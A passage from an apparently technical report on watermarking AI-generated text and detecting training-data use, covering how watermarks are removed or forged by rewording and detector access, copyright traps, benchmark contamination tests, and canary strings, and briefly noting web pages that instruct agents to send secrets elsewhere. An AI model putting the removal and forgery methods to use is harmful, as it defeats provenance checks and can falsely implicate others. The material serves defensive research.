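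In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), Milis, Sander and colleagues at Meta tested other methods on answers averaging about 360 tokens, at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%. After random changes to 10% of the words, the detector missed 1.5% of texts marked by Gumbel sampling with one key, 6.7% of those marked with two keys (the arrangement in Meta's TextSeal) and 8.6% of those marked with the green list. When a language model reworded the whole text, the detector missed 70% with one key, 82% with two keys and 90% with the green list.

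The tests that make Gumbel sampling look much more robust than textGrain used texts that were not comparable. Meta used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, at a setting that allows a lot of variation in word choice, and textGrain deliberately gives up some signal to keep repeated answers varied. Both companies' results support the conclusion that a watermark can survive someone fixing a few words in a long answer but will often disappear when someone rewords it throughout.

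Losing the watermark after heavy editing is not always a failure of the method. Puccetti treats changes to half the words as the worst case a method should be expected to handle, because after enough rewriting the AI has only assisted a human author. Flagging such a text would mislead readers about who wrote it, even though some of the words came from the AI.

### Can someone always remove a watermark?

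Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove a theorem about attackers who are willing to keep rewriting. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with limited computing power can remove it without significantly lowering the quality of the text. A weak watermark resists only a specified set of changes, such as edits to a small share of the words. Their theorem says that strong watermarks are impossible if four premises hold:

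1. The attacker can judge whether a changed text answers the prompt as well as the original did.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality.
3. A practical number of such changes can lead from the original to more or less any other good answer.
4. Marked texts are a small share of all good answers.

An attacker who keeps changing a watermarked answer, and rejects changes that lower its quality, will probably end up with a good answer that has no watermark. The attacker can do this without having the key or knowing which watermarking method the provider used.

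The fourth premise is hard to deny, because a detector with a low false-positive rate can flag only a small share of the good answers that people or other models might write. The other premises are claims about what attackers can do in practice. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker's own model is weaker than the watermarked one, because an attacker with an equally good model could use it to write a new answer instead.

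The attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning of the original either. A student can accept any essay on the topic that would get the same grade. Someone spreading a false claim has to keep that claim, which leaves fewer acceptable texts, though probably still a great many.

To show that the premises are realistic, Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three watermarking methods with Llama 2 7B. For the green list, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, too low to count as a detection even at a false-positive rate of 5%. The other two methods also lost their signals. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the originals only slightly better on average, but its score covers only the cases in which the attack succeeded.

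Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested the premises separately. For the first, they asked people to compare 795 altered texts with their originals and say which was better. They then measured how well automatic judges could predict whether the alteration had preserved quality. The best judge, a version of GPT-4o with extra training for the task, had an F1 score of 77%, which reflects both false approvals and false rejections. An attack may use its judge hundreds of times, so these errors accumulate.

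To test the third premise, they took two answers to the same prompt, repeatedly altered one of them and asked a language model which answer the result came from. If the changes had led to a random good answer, the model could only have guessed. In 4,555 tests, some of them after 1,000 word-level changes, Llama 3.1 70B identified the source 98.8% of the time, and two stronger models resolved the remaining cases.

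This is good evidence against the third premise as stated, but it weakens the conclusion less. An attacker has to remove the watermark, not every trace of the text's origin. A thorough paraphrase may keep the original's structure and examples, which make it easy to trace, but replace almost all the word choices that carried the watermark.

The attack's success rate is more direct evidence. Across three watermarking methods, Harel-Canada and colleagues removed the mark 26% of the time, and only 10% of the time once human reviewers had excluded texts whose quality had dropped. These rates seem to conflict with the 70 to 90% that Milis and colleagues achieved just by having a model reword the text. Much of the gap probably comes from how the two studies judged quality. Milis and colleagues used an automatic score of how closely the new text resembled the old one, and did not have people check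 whether it was still as good.

Puccetti understates the work of Zhang and colleagues by presenting their theorem as a mainly theoretical result that later experiments called into question. Zhang and colleagues also ran experiments, and they predicted that the theorem's premises would become easier to satisfy as models improved. The automatic judges in the reply relied on models from 2024 and earlier, so their 77% is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with a model from late 2026. The reply does show that removing a watermark without losing quality was harder than the theorem suggested, but it gives little reason to expect a watermark to stop a determined attacker today.

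### What proofs of robustness cover

The theorem does not rule out guarantees against limited editing. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) uses the same green list at every position. Because the list no longer depends on the preceding tokens, replacing one token can lower the green count by at most one. Suppose a 400-token text has 260 green tokens where chance would give 200, for a z-score of 6. Replacing 20 tokens can reduce the count to 240 at worst, for a z-score of 4, which is the threshold that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used.

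Zhang and colleagues nevertheless removed this watermark too, lowering its average z-score from 8.2 to 1.5. This is compatible with the proof, which limits how much a given number of edits can weaken the watermark but not how many edits an attack can make.

A fixed list is also easier for outsiders to learn from marked text, and anyone who learns it can write new text that passes the test. Methods that use more of the preceding tokens are harder to learn but lose more evidence with each edit. In experiments by Milis and colleagues, an attack that had learned the watermark from a collection of outputs could forge it in most texts when the scheme used two preceding tokens, but succeeded at most 3% of the time when the scheme used three. In the table above, the third token lowers the evidence that survives a 25% edit from 42% to 32%.

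### Why a forged mark is worse than a missing one

If a watermark is missing, an investigator is no worse off than if there had never been one, and can still use account records, witnesses and the text itself. A forged watermark implicates the wrong party with evidence that appears mathematically certain.

The p-value does not protect against forgery, because it applies only to text written without any knowledge of the key. A forger has learned something about the key's pattern and uses it to try to get a high score.

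*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees. "Soundness" is the ordinary low false-positive rate, which covers only text written independently of the key. "Unforgeability" means that even someone who has seen many marked outputs, and can check texts against the detector, cannot produce a text that passes unless it closely resembles one of those outputs. Soundness is enough for a company that wants to keep its own models' output out of its training data and can accept discarding some human writing by mistake, but a court or newspaper that wants to establish whose model produced a harmful document also needs unforgeability.

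Honest writers can also fall outside the soundness guarantee. A person who heavily rewrites a marked answer may keep enough of its word choices to affect the score. Lin and colleagues add that as marked text spreads, even text written entirely by people may come to correlate with the keys. In both cases, the assumption behind the p-value fails without any intent to forge.

Forgery works in practice, at least against some methods. *TANGO* (2026), a paper on watermarking a newer type of language model, cites experiments in which attackers needed only a modest number of marked texts to learn a green list well enough to forge or remove the mark. Puccetti describes a second route, in which a model trained on another company's marked output learns the watermark and reproduces it in its own text.

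Making a watermark more robust can make forgery easier. If a mark survives changes to 10% of the words, it also survives when those changes reverse the meaning of a sentence or insert somebody's name into an accusation. Digital signatures are hard to forge but easy to remove. Puccetti concludes that no current technique is strong against both forgery and removal. Using a watermark and a signature together doesn't fully solve the problem, because an attacker can remove the signature and then edit the marked text.

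Lin and colleagues construct a scheme that comes closer. Apart from a negligible chance of error, it verifies a text if and only if the text is close to something the model wrote. It can also recover the original passage from an altered copy. For example, changing "is now safe" to "is not safe" replaces only one letter, so the altered version would still be close enough to pass, but an investigator who could see both versions would know that the model had written "now". The guarantee covers replaced text but not inserted or deleted words.

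In 2025, Aremu and colleagues proposed a simpler defence called randomised key selection. The provider draws one of several secret keys for each request, so an attacker who collects marked texts gets a mixture of patterns and has trouble learning any one of them. The provider can then accept a text as genuine only if exactly one key matches it. Mistral's Keyrings selects keys in a similar way, mainly to keep replies varied. As in any system with many keys, the provider has to make each test stricter to avoid extra false alarms.

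### Secret keys and public detectors

Most providers keep their detectors private because an attacker could use one to check whether each attempt to remove or forge a mark had worked. Secrecy also creates a conflict of interest, because a provider accused of producing something harmful would be running the test that could clear it.

Milis and colleagues measured how much attackers gain from three kinds of access. The table gives their results for Gumbel sampling with one key, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Removal succeeds when the detector misses a watermarked text, and forgery succeeds when it flags an answer that a person wrote.

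| What the attacker can see | Removal by rewording | Removal by changing 10% of words | Forgery by rewording | Forgery by changing 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 70% | 1.5% | 0% | 0.2% |
| A yes-or-no verdict | 81% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| A score for every token | 99.9% | 72% | 21% | 56% |

The success of removal and forgery depends heavily on how much the detector reveals. Token scores make removal almost certain and forgery practical, and Milis and colleagues found that publishing a p-value for the whole text is about as risky. A yes-or-no verdict adds little to either attack. It helps somewhat with removal because the attacker knows when to stop, but each attempt requires a query, and the provider can limit each person's queries.

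They also propose publishing half of the watermark. TextSeal already divides its tokens between two keys, so Meta could release a detector for one key and keep the other secret. An attacker guided by the public detector would change the public score more than the private one. The provider can look for that imbalance by adding up the differences over all n tokens:

T = (s_pub,1 − s_priv,1) + … + (s_pub,n − s_priv,n)

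Here s_pub and s_priv are a token's scores under the public and private keys. If nobody has tampered with a text, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative, whether or not the text is marked. The software can therefore reverse the signs at random many times and count how often the total is at least as extreme as the real one. A large positive T suggests forgery, and a large negative T suggests removal.

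The private test catches many attackers who don't expect it. Attackers who do expect it can try to change the public score just enough to pass both tests. When they could see token scores and forged the mark by changing words, up to 45% of their forgeries succeeded. Milis and colleagues call the remaining risk "real but bounded", which understates a failure rate that high. The public detector accepted nearly all of these forgeries, so the public would have no warning until the provider ran its private test. When attackers saw only a yes-or-no verdict, forgery succeeded about as often as chance, and removal succeeded about as often as with no detector. This evidence strongly favors a public detector that gives only verdicts over one that gives scores.

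The public detector would also be weaker than the provider's two-key test. About half the tokens carry no signal under the public key but still add noise, so the public detector needs roughly twice as much text to reach the same confidence.

*DHMark* (2026) distinguishes public detection, where anyone can run the test, from public verifiability, where anyone can check the evidence but only the authorised issuer can create it. Cryptographic signatures hidden in the text can provide public verifiability, but Milis and colleagues point out that existing versions either need an unbroken stretch of the original text to survive or are impractical for predictable text.

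Another approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *DHMark* describes a system called PVMark that uses them to show that a provider ran its private detector correctly, without disclosing the key, so an outsider would not have to take the provider's word for the result. A company that wanted to check a confidential document would still have to show it to the provider.

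### Models that anyone can download

The sampling software adds an ordinary output watermark, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can replace that software. The model computes the same probabilities either way, so its text would then have no watermark.

For open-weight models, the watermark has to be in the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to compute its probabilities. Puccetti calls this structural marking and recommends it for these models. One method is to train the model on text that carries an output watermark until the model favours the same tokens without special sampling software. A forger can use the same kind of training to copy somebody else's watermark.

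Results for structural marking are so far weaker than for ordinary output watermarks. Puccetti rates it a grade lower on detection because it leaves a fainter signal, and also considers it easier for outsiders to learn. Fewer researchers have studied it, and most of the evidence for it is experimental, without the statistical guarantees of keyed sampling.

Further training is a particular threat to watermarks in open-weight models. People download these models largely to adapt them, for example to medical notes or a new language, and they usually train them on unmarked text. This teaches the model to match the token choices in that text, which can gradually erase the preferences that make up the watermark. A hospital could remove the watermark this way without knowing it was there, and someone else could do so deliberately.

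No proof can rule out removal by every possible attacker. Any proof that a watermark resists removal must at least assume that the attacker cannot train an equally good model from scratch, because an attacker who could would not need the watermarked one.

A watermark too faint to identify a single text may still be enough to identify a model. Someone tracing an anonymous post has only that post to test, but the owner of the French-language fingerprint described earlier, which is a watermark in the weights, can combine many replies before testing for it.

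Even a mark that survived all further training would reveal less than one added by a provider's own service, because anyone with the weights can produce marked text. Detecting the mark would identify the model or one of its descendants, but not who ran it. A developer that also sells access to the model would need a different key for its own service to distinguish its output from everyone else's.

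## Detecting that protected text was used in training

Developers seldom publish their training data, so an owner who suspects a company of training on their documents can usually examine only the model. Most tests start by measuring how well the model predicts the documents. The usual measure is the loss, which is the average of −ln(p) over a text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so an unusually low loss suggests that the text was included, but it is hard to know what the loss would have been if the model had not been trained on the text.

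### Why ordinary membership inference gives weak evidence

The false-positive rate of a membership-inference test is how often it flags a document that the model never trained on. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that measuring this rate would require training the same model repeatedly without the document and counting how often its loss on the document was just as low. Outsiders don't have the data for this, and it would be far too expensive anyway. Researchers usually run the test on other texts that the model cannot have trained on, and treat the share it flags as the false-positive rate.

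That share is only informative if the other texts are just like the one in dispute, and they rarely are. The most common comparison is with articles published after the model's training ended. But a model from 2020 will predict a report on a 2014 hurricane better than one on a 2023 referendum even if it trained on neither, because other texts in its training data mention the hurricane. Using texts from just before and just after the training cutoff reduces this difference. But the owner can then test only documents from a short period, and the developer may have collected that source years before the cutoff.

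Unpublished drafts of the same document are a flawed comparison, because the final version tends to be more polished and because publication changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally well have written about Leo Osborne. If a developer removed every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data, the model would still predict the published text better than a version about Leo Osborne, because it trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites about Harry Potter. A test that compared the two versions would wrongly flag the model as trained on the books.

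Often, training also leaves little signal to detect. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tested two leading methods on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, using 500 books from its training data and 500 they had held out. They measured the AUC, the probability that a method rates a random training book as more likely to have been used in training than a random held-out book. Guessing gives 0.5. The methods scored 0.513 and 0.524, compared with 0.86 and 0.88 in the original studies, which used larger models. Meeus and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller model memorising less. Part of it may also be because they assigned books to the two groups at random, which made the comparison cleaner.

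### Ranking one random mark against many

An owner can get a known false-positive rate by making a random choice before publishing. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to an article. There are a billion such numbers, and whatever the model's quirks, only 1,000 of them can be among the 1,000 with the lowest loss. If the number had no influence on the model's training, the site had one chance in a million of drawing one of those. In general, if the owner draws one of N marks and flags the model only when that mark is among the k with the lowest loss:

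false-positive rate ≤ k / N

The randomness comes from the owner's choice of mark, so nobody has to know how the developer trained the model. The mark should also be meaningless, like a random nine-digit number, so that it is unlikely to appear in other people's writing. Many people write about Harry Potter, so a model could learn about the books without training on them.

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, built a practical test on this principle:

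1. The owner draws a random string of characters, such as "MPadd*t6Ex".
2. The owner adds the string to every document in the collection before publishing it, perhaps in a part of the web page that browsers don't display.
3. When a suspect model comes out, the owner draws many more strings in the same way and publishes none of them.
4. The owner computes the model's average loss on every string, including the published one, and ranks them from lowest to highest.

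The p-value is the published string's rank divided by the total number of strings. If the published string ranks first against 999 unused strings, the p-value is 0.001. If it ranks 30th, the p-value is 0.03. With 1,000 strings, the p-value can't fall below 0.001, however low the loss is, but the owner can draw more unused strings at any time. Ranking first among 100,000 gives a p-value of 0.00001.

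Whether the published string comes first depends on how far training lowers its loss and how much the losses of the unused strings vary. Suppose the unused strings have an average loss of 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the published string has a loss of 5.2. Its loss is then four standard deviations below the average. If every string were four times as long, the random variation would average out more, and the standard deviation would fall to about 0.1. The same loss of 5.2 would then be eight standard deviations below the average.

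Wei and colleagues found both effects in small models trained on 100 million tokens. Marking more documents lowered the loss on the published string quickly at first, but had little further effect beyond about 200 documents. After that, only a longer string made the test much stronger.

They also marked 256 documents with an 80-character string and varied the size of the model and its training data. As the training data grew towards 12 billion tokens, the trace of the string faded in a model with 70 million parameters, but the loss on the string barely changed in one with 410 million. Larger models memorise more, which partly offsets the mark being a smaller share of the data.

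Nobody had planted marks in a very large model, so Wei and colleagues looked for accidental ones in BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and mostly public training data. They used hashes, random-looking strings of letters and digits that a computer calculates from a file and that appear on programmers' forums. They counted how often each hash occurred in the training data and compared the model's loss on it with its loss on random strings of the same kind. They could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times, though that figure is a rough one, read from a scatter of a few dozen hashes at a lenient threshold of two standard deviations. The loss on some 128-character hashes was more than ten standard deviations below the average for random strings after as few as 12 occurrences, while 32-character hashes needed over 100 occurrences to reach that level.

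Visible strings of gibberish are awkward in a document, so Wei and colleagues also tried replacing letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets. A random pattern of replacements for each word was about as detectable as a 20-character string. The method works less well when several publishers use it, because the model trains on so many odd spellings that it also gets better at predicting the unused patterns. The replacements also interfere with search engines and other software that reads the text.

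### Copyright traps

Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets to their maps to catch anyone who copied them. Meeus and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. They planted invented passages in public-domain books, one per book, and included the books in the training data of CroissantLLM, the 1.3-billion-parameter model mentioned above. A language model generated the passages, so they contained words rather than random characters. The table gives the AUC of the best of three detection methods that do not use the surrounding text.

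| Length of trap | 1 copy in the book | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.545 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.543 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only the longest trap with the most copies worked reasonably well. It was 100 tokens long and repeated a thousand times, which comes to 100,000 tokens, slightly more than the average book in the collection. Novelists would not print that much repeated text, but a website could hide it from readers. Meeus and colleagues put a trap in an invisible part of a web page and confirmed that a common web crawler collected it.

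Even a test with an AUC of 0.748 gives only weak evidence about one book. If the scores of trapped and untrapped texts follow bell curves of the same width, the test would catch only about 8% of trapped books at a false-positive rate of 1%. A publisher could get stronger evidence by combining the scores of many books. Under the same assumption, the combined score for 25 books, each with its own trap, would average 4.7 standard deviations above chance.

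These results look much worse than those for BLOOM, probably because any one passage had far less influence on CroissantLLM, which trained on about 2,300 tokens per parameter, compared with about two for BLOOM. Less predictable passages were also easier to detect. Among the 100-token traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to 0.8 for the least, and random characters are less predictable still. An owner marking text to detect its use in a small model with a very large training set should expect results closer to those of the traps.

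Meeus and colleagues report only an AUC because they did not use a ranking test. But they generated their traps at random and kept similar traps out of the training data. An owner who did the same could get a valid p-value by ranking the published trap against the unused traps.

### Text that passes its watermark on

An output watermark is harder to remove than random strings or repeated passages, which are easy to delete once somebody notices them. A model trained on watermarked text also learns some of its word choices. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call such text radioactive in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. They had Llama 2 write 100,000 instructions with answers, using a green list that depended on the two preceding tokens. They then trained an older model, Llama 1, on mixtures of this text and similar text without a watermark.

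Running the ordinary detector on the second model's output doesn't work well. Each pair of preceding tokens has its own green list, so the model learns to favour green tokens only after pairs that appeared in the marked text, and most of its output contains other pairs. Sander and colleagues therefore tested the model on pairs from marked text. When they had the model's weights, they fed marked text through it and counted how often its most likely next token was green. When they could only send prompts, they collected about 1.5 million tokens of replies and scored those that followed pairs common in the marked text. The table shows what share of the training text had to be marked for detection.

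| What the investigator has | With the suspect model's weights | With replies only |
|---|---|---|
| The marked texts that the developer may have used | 1% marked, p below 10⁻³⁰ | 1% marked, p below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Other marked texts from the same source | 5% marked, p below 10⁻⁵ | about 10% marked, p below 10⁻⁵ |

These p-values can lead an investigator to accuse an innocent developer if the test counts tokens that the model repeated from its prompt. A prompt taken from marked text is full of green tokens, and any model may repeat some of them in its reply. When Sander and colleagues counted these repetitions, models that had never trained on marked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ in the test that used only replies. When they excluded every token whose preceding pair of tokens had already appeared in the prompt, the average rose to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for clean models.

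Training on marked text is much harder to detect when the watermark depends on more preceding tokens. In tests on only 30,000 tokens of replies from models trained entirely on marked text, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ when the green list depended on one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. Gumbel sampling showed the same pattern. A longer run of tokens recurs less often, so the model has less chance to learn what follows it. SynthID-Text normally uses four preceding tokens, which makes it less suited to catching imitators.

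Later work suggests that the problem is manageable. In *TextSeal*, Meta's researchers had a model write out its reasoning on problems that a smaller model could not yet solve, and trained the smaller model on the results, a process called distillation. With three preceding tokens, the traces of TextSeal, Gumbel sampling and SynthID-Text were all far above the detection threshold.

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) compares a method designed for distillation with the green list on school mathematics problems. For each method, the researchers generated marked answers and trained a student model on them 100 times. They also trained students on unmarked answers to check whether the theoretical p-values matched the actual rate of false positives. This is more convincing than testing one or two such students, because a small error in the theory may only show up across many.

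A rival may use a model as a grader without copying any of its text. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes how the model's owner can bias its scores slightly according to a secret code. A student model trained to earn high scores then picks up the code in the form of its answers and in how it solves problems. The trace was still detectable after further training, although a deliberate attempt to remove it weakened it more.

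Further training also weakens the trace that radioactive text leaves in a model. In the 2024 experiments, a second round of training on human writing raised the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that such training can stop a model from producing a watermark it had learned. A weaker trace may still be detectable across tens of thousands of predictions.

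### Rewriting documents so that they carry a watermark

Most protected documents are written by people, so they have no output watermark. An owner can add one by having a language model rewrite each document with watermarking turned on, and then publish the rewritten version.

In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) applied this to benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to compare models. Training on the questions inflates a model's score. The team rewrote three benchmarks, then trained billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens, with the rewritten questions and their answers included a set number of times. The table gives the accuracy gain in percentage points and the p-value for each benchmark.

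| Times included | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU (5,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, p = 0.5 | 0, p = 0.5 | 0, p = 0.13 |
| 4 | +4.3, p = 0.001 | +3.1, p = 0.06 | +5.1, p = 0.000002 |
| 8 | +9.5, p = 0.000003 | +9.9, p = 0.00003 | +10.2, p below 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | +18.2, p below 10⁻¹² | +24.9, p below 10⁻¹² | +23.5, p below 10⁻¹² |

After 16 inclusions, only 53% of the model's predictions on ARC-Easy were green, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But the test covered 47,000 tokens, so the standard deviation was 0.23 percentage points and the excess was 13 standard deviations. ARC-Challenge gave the weakest evidence for a similar gain in accuracy because it was the shortest of the three benchmarks. Smaller models needed more inclusions to gain the same number of points, but the p-value for a given gain was about the same. The test therefore roughly measures how much the model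 benefited, which is what users of a benchmark care about.

Sander and colleagues describe the p-value as an upper limit on the probability that the model did not train on the benchmark. That probability also depends on how common contaminated models are, so their description is wrong, and the mistake is serious for anyone making an accusation.

Their method needs every token the model predicts. Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, combine rewriting with the comparison that Wei and colleagues use. The owner makes several rewrites of each document, each with a watermark from a different key, publishes one at random and keeps the others private. The test uses perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. For each document i, the owner computes:

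d_i = perplexity of the published version − average perplexity of the private versions

A model that trained on the published versions should give mostly negative differences. For n documents with an average difference d̄ and a standard deviation s, the owner computes the t-statistic, t = d̄ / (s/√n), and uses it to find a p-value. Comparing versions of the same document removes most of the variation between documents, such as how familiar their subjects are.

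Rastogi and colleagues inserted four benchmarks once each into 6.7 billion tokens of training data, each less than 0.001% of the total. Their test for whether a model had trained on the benchmarks gave p-values from 0.0007 down to 0.000007. Rewriting the benchmarks without watermarks gave p-values between 0.02 and 0.001, so the different keys helped considerably. The test did not flag models that had never trained on the questions. It also did not flag new questions with the same keys as those in the training data, so it had detected the documents and not just a preference for the key.

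The owner must choose at random which version to publish, because publishing the best-written one repeats the mistake of comparing a finished article with its drafts. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a similar problem with tests that count green tokens. If the owner writes ten ordinary versions and publishes the one with the most green tokens, the test can wrongly flag a model that wasn't trained on the text. That model will predict many of the same common words, and the owner has selected the text so that those words are green. The test is valid only if the watermark influences each token as the rephrasing model writes it. This kind of watermarking works better on prose than on code.

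Rewriting also changes the author's words, which a novelist or a law publisher may not accept. Sander and colleagues found that some benchmark questions no longer made sense after rewriting. *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) still recommends paraphrasing with a secret key as the most practical basis for membership tests, but others have tried to change less of the text. In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) choose random pairs of words and make small edits so that the words in each pair appear together more often. They can detect this pattern from a model's replies alone, with a p-value below 0.01, even when marked text makes up less than 5% of the tokens in the last stage of training. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces selected words with less predictable synonyms, which makes a text easier for a model to memorise. This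 improves the AUC of ordinary membership inference, but because the method always favours unusual words, it provides no random alternatives to rank the marked text against.

### How output watermarks affect memorised text

A provider's own output watermark can also change what an investigator finds. *Can Watermarking Large Language Models Prevent Copyrighted Text Generation* (Panaitescu-Liess, Che and colleagues, 2024) tests whether green-list watermarks stop models from reciting their training data. About half the tokens in a memorised passage will be off the green list, and the watermark makes the model less likely to choose them.

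In Llama-30B, a green-list boost of δ = 10 multiplied the lowest perplexity among a set of 32-word training passages by 5.1. The probability of a passage is its perplexity raised to the power of minus its length, so for 32 tokens the probability fell by a factor of 5.1³², or about 4 × 10²².

We can infer little from that number about the watermarks that companies use, because it comes from a boost of 10, which multiplies the weight of green tokens by 22,000. The more usual boost of 2 multiplies it by 7.4. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also trained a model on a book excerpt 50 times. With a boost of 2, the standard green list made the excerpt only about four to five times less likely in the least favourable of 20 runs. Random noise as strong as the watermark suppressed memorised text about as well, so the protection comes from distorting the model's probabilities. The distortion-free schemes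 of 2026 are designed to avoid that distortion, so they should not give copyright owners this protection.

The same distortion makes membership inference harder because it alters the probabilities the investigator sees. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that watermarking with δ = 10 lowered the AUC by up to 16.4 percentage points, from 70.5% to 54.1%, although many of the drops were only one or two points. An investigator who has the provider's key can partly correct for this by dividing the probability of each green token by e^δ, which recovered up to 4.8 points for one method.

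The output watermark should affect a ranking test less. It distorts the model's loss on published and unused strings alike, and the provider chose the watermark's key without knowing which string the owner would publish. The distortion therefore adds noise that may hide a real trace, but it does not make false positives more common.

### Reasons a test may find nothing

Most developers remove duplicate documents from their training data, but this leaves intact a string that appears in many different documents. Some also remove repeated passages, which could delete all but one copy of a trap. Meeus and colleagues consider removing repeated passages too expensive for most developers, and found that common quality filters did not remove their traps. Making the copies slightly different can protect them from the removal of exact duplicates. In *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024),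 changing 4 of the 100 tokens in each copy of a trap reduced the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87.

A developer who looks for watermarks can easily find and delete random strings, and can use software to convert lookalike letters back to ordinary ones. For this reason, *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) plants invented facts in natural prose, which filters are less likely to catch. Watermarked rewrites have no suspicious passages to delete, but Sander and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could escape detection by rewording a benchmark's questions or training only on its answers.

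Access to the model is often a bigger obstacle. The tests by Wei and colleagues and by Rastogi and colleagues need the model's loss on chosen texts. Anyone can compute this for an open-weight model, but many commercial services don't provide it. The provider could run the test itself, but the text's owner would then depend on the accused party to report the result. Tests that use only the model's replies don't need access to the loss, but they require thousands of queries or a larger share of marked training data. Invented facts are the easiest to check because the owner can ask the model about them.

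None of these methods helps with documents that were online before their owner began marking them. A newspaper that marks its archive today changes only its own copies, and a developer may have collected the old versions years ago. The owner's best evidence is then a long passage that the model reproduces from a short prompt. Zhang and colleagues accept this as sound evidence if the passage is too long and unpredictable for the model to have produced it by chance or copied it from the prompt. The New York Times relied on such passages when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Few owners can do the same, because most texts don't appear on the web often enough for a model to memorise them word for word.

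### What a positive result proves about permission

A very low p-value from a sound test is good evidence that the developer trained on text that carried the mark. It doesn't show where the developer got that text. Websites quote articles, archives keep copies and pirates repost whole books, and any copy that includes the marked part carries the mark too. If the mark is a random string in a page's code, anyone who finds it can also paste it into other pages, and a model trained on those pages will test positive even if its training data included none of the owner's documents.

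The problem is greater for companies that want to catch developers training on their models' output. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026), Anthropic said that every Claude model released after 2 August 2026 would watermark all its text and that users could not turn this off. Users publish Claude's writing on blogs, forums and company websites, so a developer that collects ordinary web pages may train on a lot of marked text without ever using Claude. Anthropic would have a stronger case if the trace were concentrated in unpublished answers sent to one customer's account.

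A document owner could narrow down the source of a copy by giving each outlet its own mark, for example one for the public website and another for a paid archive. If only the archive's mark produced a low p-value, the copy probably came from a subscriber. The owner would have to make the threshold stricter for each additional mark. The owner should also deposit a dated record of all the marks with a third party before publishing. Otherwise, the developer could object that the owner had searched for a string on which the model happened to have a low loss, then claimed to have published it.

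Even if nobody disputes where the text came from, the developer may have been entitled to use it, either because it bought a licence from a distributor or because the law allows the use. Wei and colleagues point out that training on a copyrighted work is not automatically infringement, although proof of training can be an important part of a case. They also note that European law lets rightholders opt out of data mining by anyone other than academic researchers. A mark can help show that a copy was made after an opt-out. If the owner opted out in February and the marked string first appeared online in March, any copy containing the string must date from after the opt-out. The developer could still reply that it took the text from a third party's page that had no opt-out notice.

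Few of these complications apply to benchmarks. If a model was trained on a benchmark's questions, its inflated score is misleading whether the developer copied them deliberately, collected them from a forum or had the author's permission. Researchers who only want to know whether to trust the score don't need to find out which of these happened.

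## Detecting confidential text that leaks while a model is running

Tests for training data can't detect the leak of a document that software has pasted into a model's input, because the text leaves no trace in the model's parameters. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* that tracing generated text can reveal the source of a privacy leak, but an output watermark doesn't help much here because it identifies the model that wrote the text, not the document the model drew on.

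The owner has one advantage here because it often controls both the model's input and its output. It can use this control in three main settings. The first is the system prompt, which is part of every conversation and which a user may try to get the assistant to recite. The second is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a private document store for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. The third is an agent that can act through tools, for example by sending email. An attacker may never talk to the agent directly, because a web page the agent reads can contain instructions to send secrets elsewhere.

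| Setting | Where the owner can plant a mark | Where the mark may come out |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | In the text of the prompt | The assistant's replies |
| Private document store | In the stored documents, or in each passage as it enters the model's input | The assistant's replies, or the answers of another company's system that holds a stolen copy |
| Agent with tools | In documents and fake passwords that the agent can read | Replies, emails, web addresses, uploaded files and anything else the agent passes to a tool |

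### Canary strings, from planting to tracing

The simplest mark is a canary string, which a company can use in five steps:

1. **Generate.** Software draws a random string, such as 16 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f), which amounts to 64 bits.
2. **Plant.** It adds the string to a prompt or document and records in a private register where the string went and when.
3. **Scan.** It compares everything the model sends out with the strings in the register, ideally before anyone receives it.
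4. **Alert.** If a string matches, it stops the reply or notifies the security team.
5. **Trace.** The team looks up the string. A string unique to one document identifies that document, and a string unique to one session identifies the conversation.

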